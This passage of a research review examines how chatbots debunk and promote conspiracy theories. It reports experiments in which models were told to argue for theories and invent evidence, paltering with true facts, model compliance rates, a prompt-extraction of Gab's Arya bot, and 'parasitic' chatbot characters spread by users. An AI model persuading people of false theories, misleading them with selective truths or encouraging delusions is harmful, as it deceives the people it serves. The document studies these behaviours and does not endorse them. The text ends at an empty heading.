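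The No Facts prompt banned alternative explanations along with evidence. When the researchers analysed the chatbot's strategies, they also included alternative explanations among the main elements of "Facts & Evidence". An alternative explanation partly acts as a frame. Someone who learns that staff in Detroit covered the windows to protect voters' private information gains both a fact and a different story about what the staff were doing. The list of 15 facts came closer to offering facts without a story, and it had almost no effect. This fits Starbird's view quite well, although the list was also not tailored to the reader.

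The evidence is also mixed on whether changing a particular belief changes the broader outlook behind it. The Republicans who became less sure of a fraud claim from 2020 did not become more confident about the 2024 count, which is what Starbird's account predicts.

Two follow-ups to the studies of new theories looked for such broader changes. After a second gunman hid on Trump's property in September 2024, the researchers surveyed 270 of the believers from their first experiment about the incident. Those who had taken part in a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth, compared with those who had not. This suggests the dialogue made some people slower to suspect a plot the next time.

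A larger follow-up was less encouraging. In late September 2025, a gunman attacked a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, and 872 believers from the Kirk experiment answered questions about it. Those who had received the debunking dialogue were just as suspicious about the attack as the others. They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. The researchers planned this analysis in advance, and it included more than three times as many participants as the one after the second attempt on Trump's life, so it deserves more weight.

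*Just the Facts* includes the most direct test of whether debunking dialogues work on people whose friends and relatives share their theory. In the second experiment, participants said how many of the people close to them had agreed with it. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the debunking dialogue still clearly lowered belief, by 7.3 points more than the control conversation, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample. The effect did not shrink significantly as agreement grew, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large reduction.

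The question also asked about people close to the participant, such as friends and family, and did not mention online communities. A QAnon baker who spent every evening online with other believers could have scored near zero if their relatives all found the theory absurd.

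## Whether chatbots persuade as well for conspiracy theories as against them

The debunking experiments suggest that people change their minds when a chatbot gives them relevant evidence. But people can rarely check that evidence during a conversation, so a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory might persuade them just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four studies with 3,996 American adults. They compared debunking conversations with what they call "bunking" conversations, in which the chatbot was told to argue that the theory was true.

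Most of the chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. They became much less effective at promoting the theories when the researchers told them to be truthful. Debunking affected what people were willing to post far more than promotion did.

### The same conversation in both directions

The earlier experiments recruited believers, whose belief scores had little room to rise. This time the researchers wanted people whose belief could rise or fall, so each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons both for believing it and for doubting it. A language model screened out descriptions that showed firm belief or firm rejection, and the researchers kept only people with belief scores between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a dialogue that either promoted the theory or debunked it.

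As in the original experiment, each conversation opened with the participant's own explanation. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to build the most compelling case it could and to argue like a confident expert. In three of the four studies, it also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The debunking prompt differed only in the side it assigned. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some of the information might not be accurate. They sent four or five messages on average.

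Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. Among its 1,092 participants, dialogues promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on average, and dialogues debunking one lowered belief by 12.1. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o available at the time. Promotion raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Neither study found a reliable difference in size between the two effects, and the standard model's safeguards made little difference.

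Participants in Study 1 started with an average belief of 55, so a dialogue promoting the conspiracy theory took them to the high 60s, slightly above where the believers in the 2024 experiment ended up after GPT-4 Turbo argued against their theories. A few minutes with a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory can therefore leave an undecided person about as convinced as a believer whom a chatbot has partly dissuaded.

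None of the four studies had a control group that talked about an unrelated topic, so some of each change might have happened anyway. In earlier experiments, scores fell by a point or two after an irrelevant chat. A similar drop in these studies would make promotion look slightly weaker than it was and debunking slightly stronger, but it would not affect the gap of about 25 points between the two groups.

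Although the average shifts were similar, debunking produced more very large ones, such as those of 40 points or more. This may be because a single fact can sometimes refute a false theory but can never prove it. Participants who start at 55 also have slightly more room to fall than to rise, which could explain part of the difference.

The researchers could not ethically leave participants with beliefs the experiment had just instilled. After a promoting dialogue, each participant read and acknowledged a notice that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and rebutted that chatbot's false claims one by one. Participants typically ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had before the first dialogue.

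This is encouraging about how easily people can recover, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The participants had just learned that a chatbot had probably misled them, and the chatbot correcting them had access to exactly what the first had said. Someone misled outside an experiment has neither advantage. Because the participants were corrected, nobody knows how long the effect of a dialogue promoting a conspiracy theory would last without a correction, whereas the effect of debunking lasted two months in one study.

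Chatbots swayed some people much more than others. Pooling the four studies, the researchers estimated that the gap between the effects of promotion and debunking was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to sway and 39.1 points in the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were swayed more in both directions. Frequent users of AI were swayed less, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people learn from experience to discount some of what chatbots tell them. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

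The gap also varied by theory, from 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive US air base in Nevada, to 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job".

### How much of an advantage the truth has

Experiments on ordinary factual questions also suggest that the truth gives a chatbot only a modest advantage. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer puzzles about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed some of the puzzles with an "advisor" instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

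In the last of their four experiments, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the final conversation, the advisor always disagreed with an answer that the participant had given with great confidence. GPT-5 persuaded participants 78 percent of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 63 percent of the time when arguing for a wrong one. For human advisors, the figures were 65 and 33 percent. Arguing for the correct answer clearly helped the humans, while the evidence that it helped GPT-5 was weaker. The experiment was too small to establish that it helped the humans more than GPT-5.

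Human advisors may have struggled to defend wrong answers because they didn't know enough, whereas GPT-5 could produce fluent calculations for both right and wrong answers. If the same is true of conspiracy theories, a chatbot could argue for a badly supported theory much more capably than its usual advocates do.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants had four conversations with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong, then a fifth in which it argued against something they correctly believed. When participants had seen the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had been wrong persuaded 21 percent of them, and the one that had been right persuaded 67 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 48 and 38 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who discuss conspiracy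 theories with a chatbot rarely get such prompt and decisive feedback, so being misled once may not make them more careful the next time.

### What happened when the chatbot had to be truthful

For Study 3, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues went back to standard GPT-4o and changed the system prompt. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". This is a truth constraint, which can be an instruction, as here, or a disposition that the developer has trained into the model.

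Debunking worked as well as before among the 818 participants. Promotion lost about two-thirds of its effect, although it still raised belief somewhat.

The promoting chatbot did worse partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. In about 15 percent of promoting conversations, it did not really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model had often started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations, about as much as in a normal debunking dialogue.

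Even when it argued for the theory, the truthful chatbot had only 64 percent of the effect that standard GPT-4o had in Study 2. The researchers attribute the overall reduction largely to the chatbot's failure to argue for its assigned side, but judging from their figures, weaker persuasion seems to have mattered at least as much. If every conversation had kept 64 percent of the standard effect, the 11.9-point increase in belief would have fallen to about 7.6 points. Including the conversations that lowered belief would reduce it further, to a little over 4 points.

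The researchers treat Study 3 as exploratory because they did not register its plan separately in advance. They also compared its results with those from their other studies, whose participants were about eleven years older on average. Still, debunking had almost the same effect in all three samples, so participants in Study 3 were probably not just harder to persuade.

### Misleading people with true statements

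The chatbot in Study 3 could still promote conspiracy theories because it did not need to say anything false. Even in Study 1, where GPT-4o had no safeguards and could make false claims, most of its claims supporting the theories were accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 26.5 percent of them false, compared with 11.8 percent of its claims against the theories.

The researchers then looked only at the quarter of conversations promoting a conspiracy theory in each study that had the most accurate claims. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Some theories have more odd facts in their favour than others, which may partly explain why these conversations were persuasive. Even so, the chatbots didn't need to make frequent false claims to increase belief.

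The collapse of 7 World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 shows how this can work. A chatbot promoting the theory of a controlled demolition could make the following points:

- No plane hit the building.
- It housed offices of the CIA and the Secret Service.
- Federal investigators accept that it fell freely for just over two seconds.

All three statements are true, and someone who hears only these could reasonably suspect explosives. The chatbot would have left out that debris from the North Tower set the building on fire, that the fires burned for about seven hours, and that the sprinklers on the lower floors had no water. The investigators concluded that the heat made the steel floor beams expand until a main column lost its support, and that the free fall came only after the building's outer columns buckled.

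Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using truthful statements to create a false impression. The classification of misleading messages in *RCMN* (2026) covers the two main techniques. One is to omit relevant context, as with the fires. The other is to encourage a conclusion that the facts do not support, such as that a building that no plane hit must have contained a bomb. The truthful but sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated misled users in a similar way.

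A model can slant true information without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models 160 imaginary situations, such as advising a customer on a financial product. Each situation came with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. The system prompt asked for either a neutral summary or one that served an institution's goal, such as getting more customers to sign up.

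The goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it did change their order and wording. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether readers reached different decisions. Their set-up also made omissions conspicuous, because each model had only six facts and had just received them all. A chatbot discussing 7 World Trade Center chooses from everything it has learned about the attacks, and a user would be much less likely to notice if it left out the fires.

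Fact-checkers can flag a false claim, but they have no specific claim to correct when a conversation misleads with true ones. People also disagree about what counts as misleading. Two members of Jones and colleagues' team who labelled the same conversations agreed less often about misleading statements than about anything else they looked for. An instruction to say only true things is a useful protection, but a chatbot would also have to avoid giving a false overall impression, which is harder to specify and check.

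### Four newer models with the same instructions

Study 4 tested four newer models on 1,272 people. The researchers left each company's safeguards in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the study was running, so the Gemini results combine both versions.

| Model | Average change in belief when told to promote, in points | Promoting conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims for the theory rated false |
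|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Across these three models, the average effect was about 20 points in each direction, well above GPT-4o's. The newer models may have argued better, but their conversations were also about twice as long and involved different participants.

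Of the three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is more evidence that a chatbot can promote a theory effectively without relying mainly on falsehoods.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent. Most people in these conversations therefore received something like a debunking dialogue, and their belief fell accordingly. GPT-5.2 behaved much as GPT-4o sometimes had under the truth constraint, although nobody had told GPT-5.2 to be truthful.

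This is the best evidence that a company can build a truth constraint into a widely used model. It isn't clear how general GPT-5.2's restraint is. Its predecessor, GPT-5, readily argued for wrong answers to Jones and colleagues' puzzles. It never openly backed down in 702 conversations, and it made false statements in 96 percent of those where it had to defend a wrong answer. However, GPT-5 was told in the prompt that participants had agreed to be deceived briefly, and a wrong belief about billiard balls does little harm. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two versions, or GPT-5.2 may be especially careful about conspiracy theories.

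A model that overrides its instructions in this way also relies on its own assessment of which theories are false, so it could be as wrong about a real plot as a chatbot instructed to debunk conspiracy theories.

Other tests suggest that companies' safeguards change unpredictably from one model version to the next. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues checked whether a chatbot had really tried to persuade, using a method from Kowal, Timm and colleagues' *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). In the original version, a model is told to persuade a simulated user of a statement, such as that corporations orchestrate Ebola outbreaks, and another model judges whether it tried, regardless of whether it succeeded. In August 2025, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nearly always tried to persuade the user of conspiracy theories when told to.

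Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test six months later in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now refused 15 to 20 percent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

In Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97 percent of the time, showing no sign that it refuses more often than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 complied far less often than GPT-5.1 had. The tests used different prompts and theories, so exact comparisons are unreliable. But Kowal and colleagues also found that compliance with requests to promote plainly harmful acts rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini.

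The companies have since replaced all four models in Study 4, and there is little published evidence on whether the newer models would promote a conspiracy theory on request. The scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to what any company's current chatbot would do.

Safeguards in commercial chatbots also don't cover open-weight models. In a student project from January 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov told four such models to argue for 100 conspiracy theories, and they tried to do so in 85 to 100 percent of cases. This was a small test by one person, but it points to a limit on what companies can do, since anyone can write the system prompt for a downloaded model and the developer cannot take the copy back.

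### What people were willing to post

In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to share each.

Five language models then scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it) without knowing which conversation its author had had, and the researchers used the middle score. To count posts that people would probably share more heavily, they combined the two ratings in a single number:

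sharing score = (position of the post − 50) × likelihood of sharing ÷ 100

A post that scores 80 for its position and has a 60 percent chance of being shared gets 30 × 60 ÷ 100, or 18. The same post with a 10 percent chance of being shared gets 3. A post against the theory gets a negative score.

The researchers also reported a simpler measure, the share of participants who would probably post for or against the theory. Participants counted as willing to post for the theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing that post above 50.

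After debunking dialogues, the share of participants willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. These are large changes after one conversation, especially among people who started out undecided.

Promotion did much less. Willingness to post for the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, but the first two came close, so promotion may well have had a small effect. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory, willingness fell by 20.8 points.

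In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking affected posting roughly three times as much as promotion did. This is a fairer comparison than the 28-fold difference the researchers calculate across the whole study, which mainly reflects GPT-5.2's refusal to promote anything.

Changes in private belief can't explain this gap, because Claude, Grok and Gemini moved belief by similar amounts in both directions. Debunking had an advantage even among participants whose belief had not moved towards the position the chatbot argued for. Some of these people apparently believed the theory as much as before but were less willing to support it in public.

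Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe. Earlier research found that most people don't want to spread false information, and that doing so can damage their reputation. On this view, a chatbot that debunks a conspiracy theory gives people a reason to fear embarrassment if they share it, while a chatbot that promotes the theory makes it seem more likely without removing the risk of embarrassment.

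This explanation is plausible for someone writing to a general audience. In a group whose members already accept the theory, posting a doubt might be the greater risk to a person's reputation, and the effect could shrink or reverse. The study can't settle this because participants only imagined "a public post on a social media platform" and faced no friends, followers or replies.

The researchers cite several studies in which people's stated willingness to share matched their actual sharing fairly well. They also argue that participants were not simply trying to please them, since a wish to please should have affected posts and beliefs equally. But moving a slider in the expected direction is easy, whereas writing a post in favour of a conspiracy theory might feel embarrassing even in an experiment.

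The automatic scoring seems good enough for such a large effect. One of the researchers scored 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models 87 percent of the time on whether a post was for or against the theory. The choice of participants is a greater concern. The Sharpie story reached most of its audience through a few large accounts, and an experiment with undecided survey-takers is weak evidence of how the owners of such accounts would respond.

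### Which chatbot people liked better

The researchers contradict themselves about how participants rated the two kinds of chatbot. In the paper's summary and closing discussion, they report that people found the promoting chatbot more informative and collaborative, and that it increased their trust in AI more. But in the results section, where they combine all four studies, they report that ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for the debunking chatbot, and that trust was slightly higher too.

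The discrepancy could have arisen because the combined analysis leaves out conversations in which the chatbot did not follow its instructions, or because the results of Study 4 differed from those of the earlier studies. It could also be a mistake, such as swapped labels. Until the researchers explain it, neither version is good evidence about which chatbot people prefer. The question matters because a chatbot that misled people would be more dangerous if it also earned more of their trust.

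### Following an instruction and agreeing unprompted

The four studies show what chatbots can do when told to promote a conspiracy theory, but not that they often do this by themselves. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, ordinary chatbots challenged most false stories.

Chatbots also usually don't affirm a false claim when a user keeps repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the user kept repeating the same false statement. Between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of replies affirmed it, depending on the model. By comparison, Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for the conspiracy theory in about nine out of ten conversations or more when researchers told them to.

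An instructed chatbot also pushes everyone towards the same conclusion, while a sycophantic one could encourage a sceptic's doubts as easily as a believer's suspicions. The rises of 12 to 23 points in these studies are therefore not estimates of how ordinary sycophancy affects belief.

The people who run a chatbot are best placed to give such an instruction, as the episodes with Grok's system prompt showed. Anyone who builds a website or an automated account with a model can do it too, and users usually can't see the instructions. A believer could also ask a chatbot for the strongest case for a theory. That person would know the answer was one-sided, but people who later read it on a forum might not.

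## What happens when chatbot answers enter a community

The experiments on promoting and debunking dialogues ended when the conversation did. Outside a study, people can post a chatbot's answer for others to read, or question the chatbot in public. Researchers have counted many of these public exchanges and run some experiments on how readers react to them. There is much less evidence from inside conspiracy communities, and most of it comes from journalists' reports.

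### Chatbots as referees in public threads

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok's account in a conversation and get a public reply. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that the question in its title was the most common message people sent Grok in the first six months.

For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. When both bots judged the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one called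 it true and the other false.

In their first estimate of Grok's accuracy, based on 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites revised figures from 188 posts, 57.9 percent for Grok and 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers. On the revised figures, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional would, but this is a fairly low standard because the professionals disagreed with one another on roughly four in ten posts.

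DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about breaking news. When a bot gives conflicting verdicts on the same event, each side can quote the one it prefers. The problem may have grown since then. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that far more manipulated material circulated in the war that began in February 2026 than in earlier conflicts.

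Many people who tag Grok are not in doubt about anything. Wack and Warren gathered 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and a Claude model classified 24.4 percent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot to mock the person who wrote the post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Users who tagged Grok more than once used it to challenge somebody's view or find supporting arguments in 18.6 percent of their requests, compared with 10.3 percent among one-time users. Repeat users also asked it to verify claims less often.

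Few people see the answers. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so most replies probably mattered only to the person who asked. The answers also give readers little to check. In the 2026 requests, only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. In the debunking experiments, most of the effect seemed to come from specific evidence.

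Grok covers many posts that nobody else checks. X also has Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers that appear under a post if enough raters with different views find them helpful. Only 3.3 percent of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a visible note. X's rules also prevent notes that confirm a post from being shown, whereas Grok judged about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Such confirmations could be useful in a community whose members reject accurate news reports.

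But Grok might also discourage people from checking claims together. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's arrival, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. They based the projection on only three months of earlier data, so something else could have caused part of the fall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts on which users tagged Grok more often were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note. Both findings could be true, because volunteers could become less active across the whole site without avoiding the posts that Grok had answered.

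All of these studies are observational, apart from an experiment that Renault and colleagues added to theirs. They record what people asked and what the bots replied, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

### What bystanders learn from a correction

Bode and Vraga (2025) argue in *Observed Correction* that onlookers understand a subject better after watching one user correct another. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports weak effects from an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Short corrections by other users slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, often not significantly, and had even less effect in the United Kingdom.

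AI corrections have done better in some experiments. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

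Burston, Sun and colleagues tested corrections of a false claim about the HPV vaccine on 1,576 parents. Parents who saw a bot correct the claim held more accurate beliefs afterward than parents who had never seen it, while a correction by another user did not have this effect. The result was more complicated when someone raised a second, related false claim, and a thread about a stolen election is likely to contain many related claims.

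*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports less encouraging results from an older experiment. The model correctly identified 90 percent of false political headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly help readers tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. Readers also believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false. They may therefore follow an AI's verdict when it is wrong, which is especially dangerous in the early hours of a rumour.

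Two experiments study how people engage with posts and corrections, which is closer to posting than to belief. In USAPP's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025), a political scientist showed people invented social media posts with randomly chosen kinds of fact-check, and reached the conclusion in the title. *Scalable Observed Correction With Generative AI* (2026) examines which features of an AI-assisted correction make people more likely to engage with it. Engagement matters because even a good correction can't do much for a community if it gets only 44 views.

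These experiments used random assignment, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the counts from X. But the participants were members of the public or parents, reading material that researchers gave them. Someone reading a QAnon board has chosen to be there and will also see how other members respond to the correction.

### Transcripts as evidence

The clearest published example of a chatbot's answer entering a conspiracy community comes from The Great Awakening, a QAnon message board. Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser and one of the movement's heroes, had called QAnon "total nonsense" in a private phone call in 2021, which was a problem for the board's members. The Daily Dot's *QAnon believers blown away by ChatGPT ‘proof’ conspiracy is real* (2024) reports that in October 2024 a member asked ChatGPT how Flynn's denial "could play into asymmetric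 psychological warfare".

The question assumed that Flynn had a hidden purpose, and ChatGPT suggested one. It replied that keeping his distance gave Flynn "plausible deniability" and let him go on supporting the movement's "digital soldiers". It added seven similar points. The member posted the answer, and others were delighted. One called it "the most concise and sensible explanation" they had ever seen and was astonished that a computer had produced it. Another admitted they had been angry with Flynn but now thought he had done what was necessary.

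One role a chatbot could play in such a group is to connect awkward material to the theory, and ChatGPT did this without adding any new facts about Flynn. His remark had been evidence against QAnon, but the answer turned it into evidence of how clever the plan was, and people who had never asked the chatbot anything used that interpretation. Cassam calls theories that absorb counterevidence in this way self-sealing.

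This is an anecdote about one thread, and enthusiastic members were probably more likely to reply than doubtful ones. But reporters elsewhere have described the same practice. Tangermann's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions* relays reporting by the Australian news site Crikey about people who hold long conversations with chatbots to "prove" their beliefs, then post the transcripts or videos. Wannenmacher's *ChatGPT als Kronzeuge* ("ChatGPT as star witness", December 2026) describes a supposed interview with an AI that revealed plans for a world war, and chatbot answers that people shared as proof that aircraft trails are a spraying programme. The article blames leading questions and chatbot answers that go along with them.

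A screenshot can also drop the context that would have made readers cautious. In October 2025, somebody drafted a Community Note falsely claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X's system never approved the note, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread anyway, and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on the draft for a tweet he later deleted. A person may well have written that draft, but a chatbot's answer can lose its context just as easily, particularly if whoever posts it crops out the question.

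### Ten answers from one source

Several members may also ask the same chatbot the same question. In an illustration with invented numbers, ten members of a forum ask one model the same leading question, and each posts the answer. All ten answers support the theory. A reader starts with even odds and thinks each answer is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the theory is true as if it is false.

If the reader treats the answers as ten independent witnesses, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times:

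1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, or 58 to 1, which is about 98 percent confidence

But all ten answers come from the same model responding to the same wording. If the other nine were bound to resemble the first, they add no evidence, and the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, which gives 60 percent. If the leading question would have produced agreement whether or not the claim was true, the reader should stay at 50 percent.

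Members can make the problem worse by posting selectively. Suppose six answers supported the theory and four opposed it, all equally strongly. A reader who saw all ten and wrongly treated them as independent would be about 69 percent confident in the theory. If the four members disappointed by their answers didn't post them, the same reader would be 92 percent confident.

The campaign against the White Helmets created a similar illusion by publishing the same accusations on many websites. Using several chatbots would help somewhat, but companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so the answers would still not be fully independent. There seems to be no study of how forum members weigh repeated chatbot answers, and some readers may realise that ten such answers repeat one opinion.

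### Groups that form around chatbot messages

Members of some online groups mainly share chatbot messages. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious character in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The pattern was rare before 2025 and became much more common in April of that year. Typically, a user introduced the character on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. The user's earlier interests then faded from the account, and sometimes the chatbot eventually wrote almost every comment.

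Users also shared ways to reproduce the characters. Lopez describes "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", collections of text that let a particular character continue in a new conversation or a different model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Users set up Reddit forums, websites and Discord chat servers to exchange this material and a loose mystical doctrine about spirals.

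These are one person's informal observations. In the discussion below the essay, Lopez reported recording 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Most of the material concerned AI consciousness and contained no secret plot, so these groups aren't conspiracy communities in the sense used here.

They do show how a private conversation can turn into a group activity. In the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied, the user's main partner was the chatbot. With a seed, a second user can produce much the same messages on their own computer and may take them as confirmation of what the first user found. This is like counting one source ten times, except that each person has watched the evidence appear. A conspiracy community could share prompts this way, although Lopez doesn't document one that did.

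Lopez compares the characters to parasites because they lead users to spread them, in ways that often harm the users. One reader objected that this leaves out the users' own beliefs, and suggested that users might be trying to help what they think are conscious beings. Lopez replied that many users also seemed to be acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Another reader argued that the impulse comes from people and that the model only amplifies it. Mehta and colleagues' analysis of private logs suggests that users and chatbots can influence each other, but nobody has done a comparable analysis of these groups.

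### Chatbots that communities build

A community that dislikes mainstream chatbots' answers can build its own chatbot. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched its chatbots in January 2024. WIRED found 91 characters there soon afterwards, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump, and users could create their own with any worldview. When a user wrote prompts designed to reveal the instructions of the default character, Arya, the chatbot listed beliefs it was supposed to hold, including that the Holocaust "narrative is exaggerated" and that the 2020 US election was rigged. When asked who won that election, Arya said Trump. A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be unreliable, but the instructions Arya listed were consistent with its answers.

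Another method is to train a model on the community's own writing. The owner of 8kun, a forum where QAnon had flourished, was doing this in early 2024, but WIRED found the results practically incoherent. Supporters of Natural News, an American website that publishes conspiracy theories about vaccines, trained a model called Neo-LLM on more than 100,000 of its articles. Greece Fact Check describes a bot that agrees with its users, coaches them and helps them write anti-vaccine petitions. Nobody outside the project seems to know how many people use it, though Tangermann reports that its promotional videos had tens of thousands of views.

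Such bots can also reach people outside the community that made them. In July 2025, Gab began inviting people on X to tag Arya as they would tag Grok. In *Gab AI*, Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, counted more than 92,000 posts tagging the bot within a few weeks, over 56,000 replies and more than nine million views. If all the views were of replies, the average would be about 160 views per reply, although a few popular replies could account for most of them. The account also tried to start conversations by asking people for their favourite conspiracy theory.

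The view counts may be unreliable. The same article reports 45 trillion views for the 44 million posts mentioning Grok, or about a million per post, which is hard to believe when the median Grok reply had 44 views.

The episode shows that a bot with openly conspiracist instructions can find an audience on a mainstream platform. Later, in June 2026, Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) reported on a similar case, in which an "uncensored" chatbot was spreading conspiracy theories about Europe.

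A model with such instructions can raise belief among undecided people, but the effect of a community's own bot on its members is less clear. Many of Gab's users probably believed the 2020 election was stolen before they spoke to Arya, so the bot had little room to make them surer. It could still help them write posts and answer objections. It also removes one possible source of correction, because its instructions present the election as rigged.

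### Whether believers would talk to a debunker

In the debunking experiments, researchers chose the chatbot, wrote its instructions and paid people to take part, whereas believers at home choose which chatbot to use, what to ask and which answers to share. The researchers who ran the original experiment acknowledged that few entrenched believers are likely to choose a chatbot that argues against them.

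Members of the Great Awakening thread reacted badly when a chatbot contradicted them, according to the Daily Dot. Another member had asked Grok the question about Flynn, and it described QAnon as a source of conspiracy theories and suggested that Flynn might have been trying to clear up misinformation. One member called ChatGPT's answers "way more based", a slang term of approval, and complained that Grok treated Q as a disinformation campaign. This member judged the two chatbots by whether they shared the group's view of Q. The thread can't show whether Grok's answer raised doubts that readers kept to themselves.

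On X, Republicans favour Grok and Democrats favour Perplexity. This split is evidence that people choose between chatbots along party lines, but not that they move to a more agreeable one after a correction. People may prefer a chatbot for its owner's politics or because it is built into the site. Asking Grok also didn't spare Republicans criticism of their own side, since Grok was more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

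No experiment seems to have directly tested whether committed believers leave a chatbot that contradicts them and pick another. A test would need to let them switch and record what they did over several weeks.

A debunking chatbot would change a community's average belief much less if few members used it. In a hypothetical forum of 1,000 believers, if 50 talked to the chatbot and their belief scores fell by 15 points each, the forum's average would fall by only 0.75 points. But if some of those 50 went back and argued with other members, they could have an important effect that this calculation leaves out.

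### One doubter in the group

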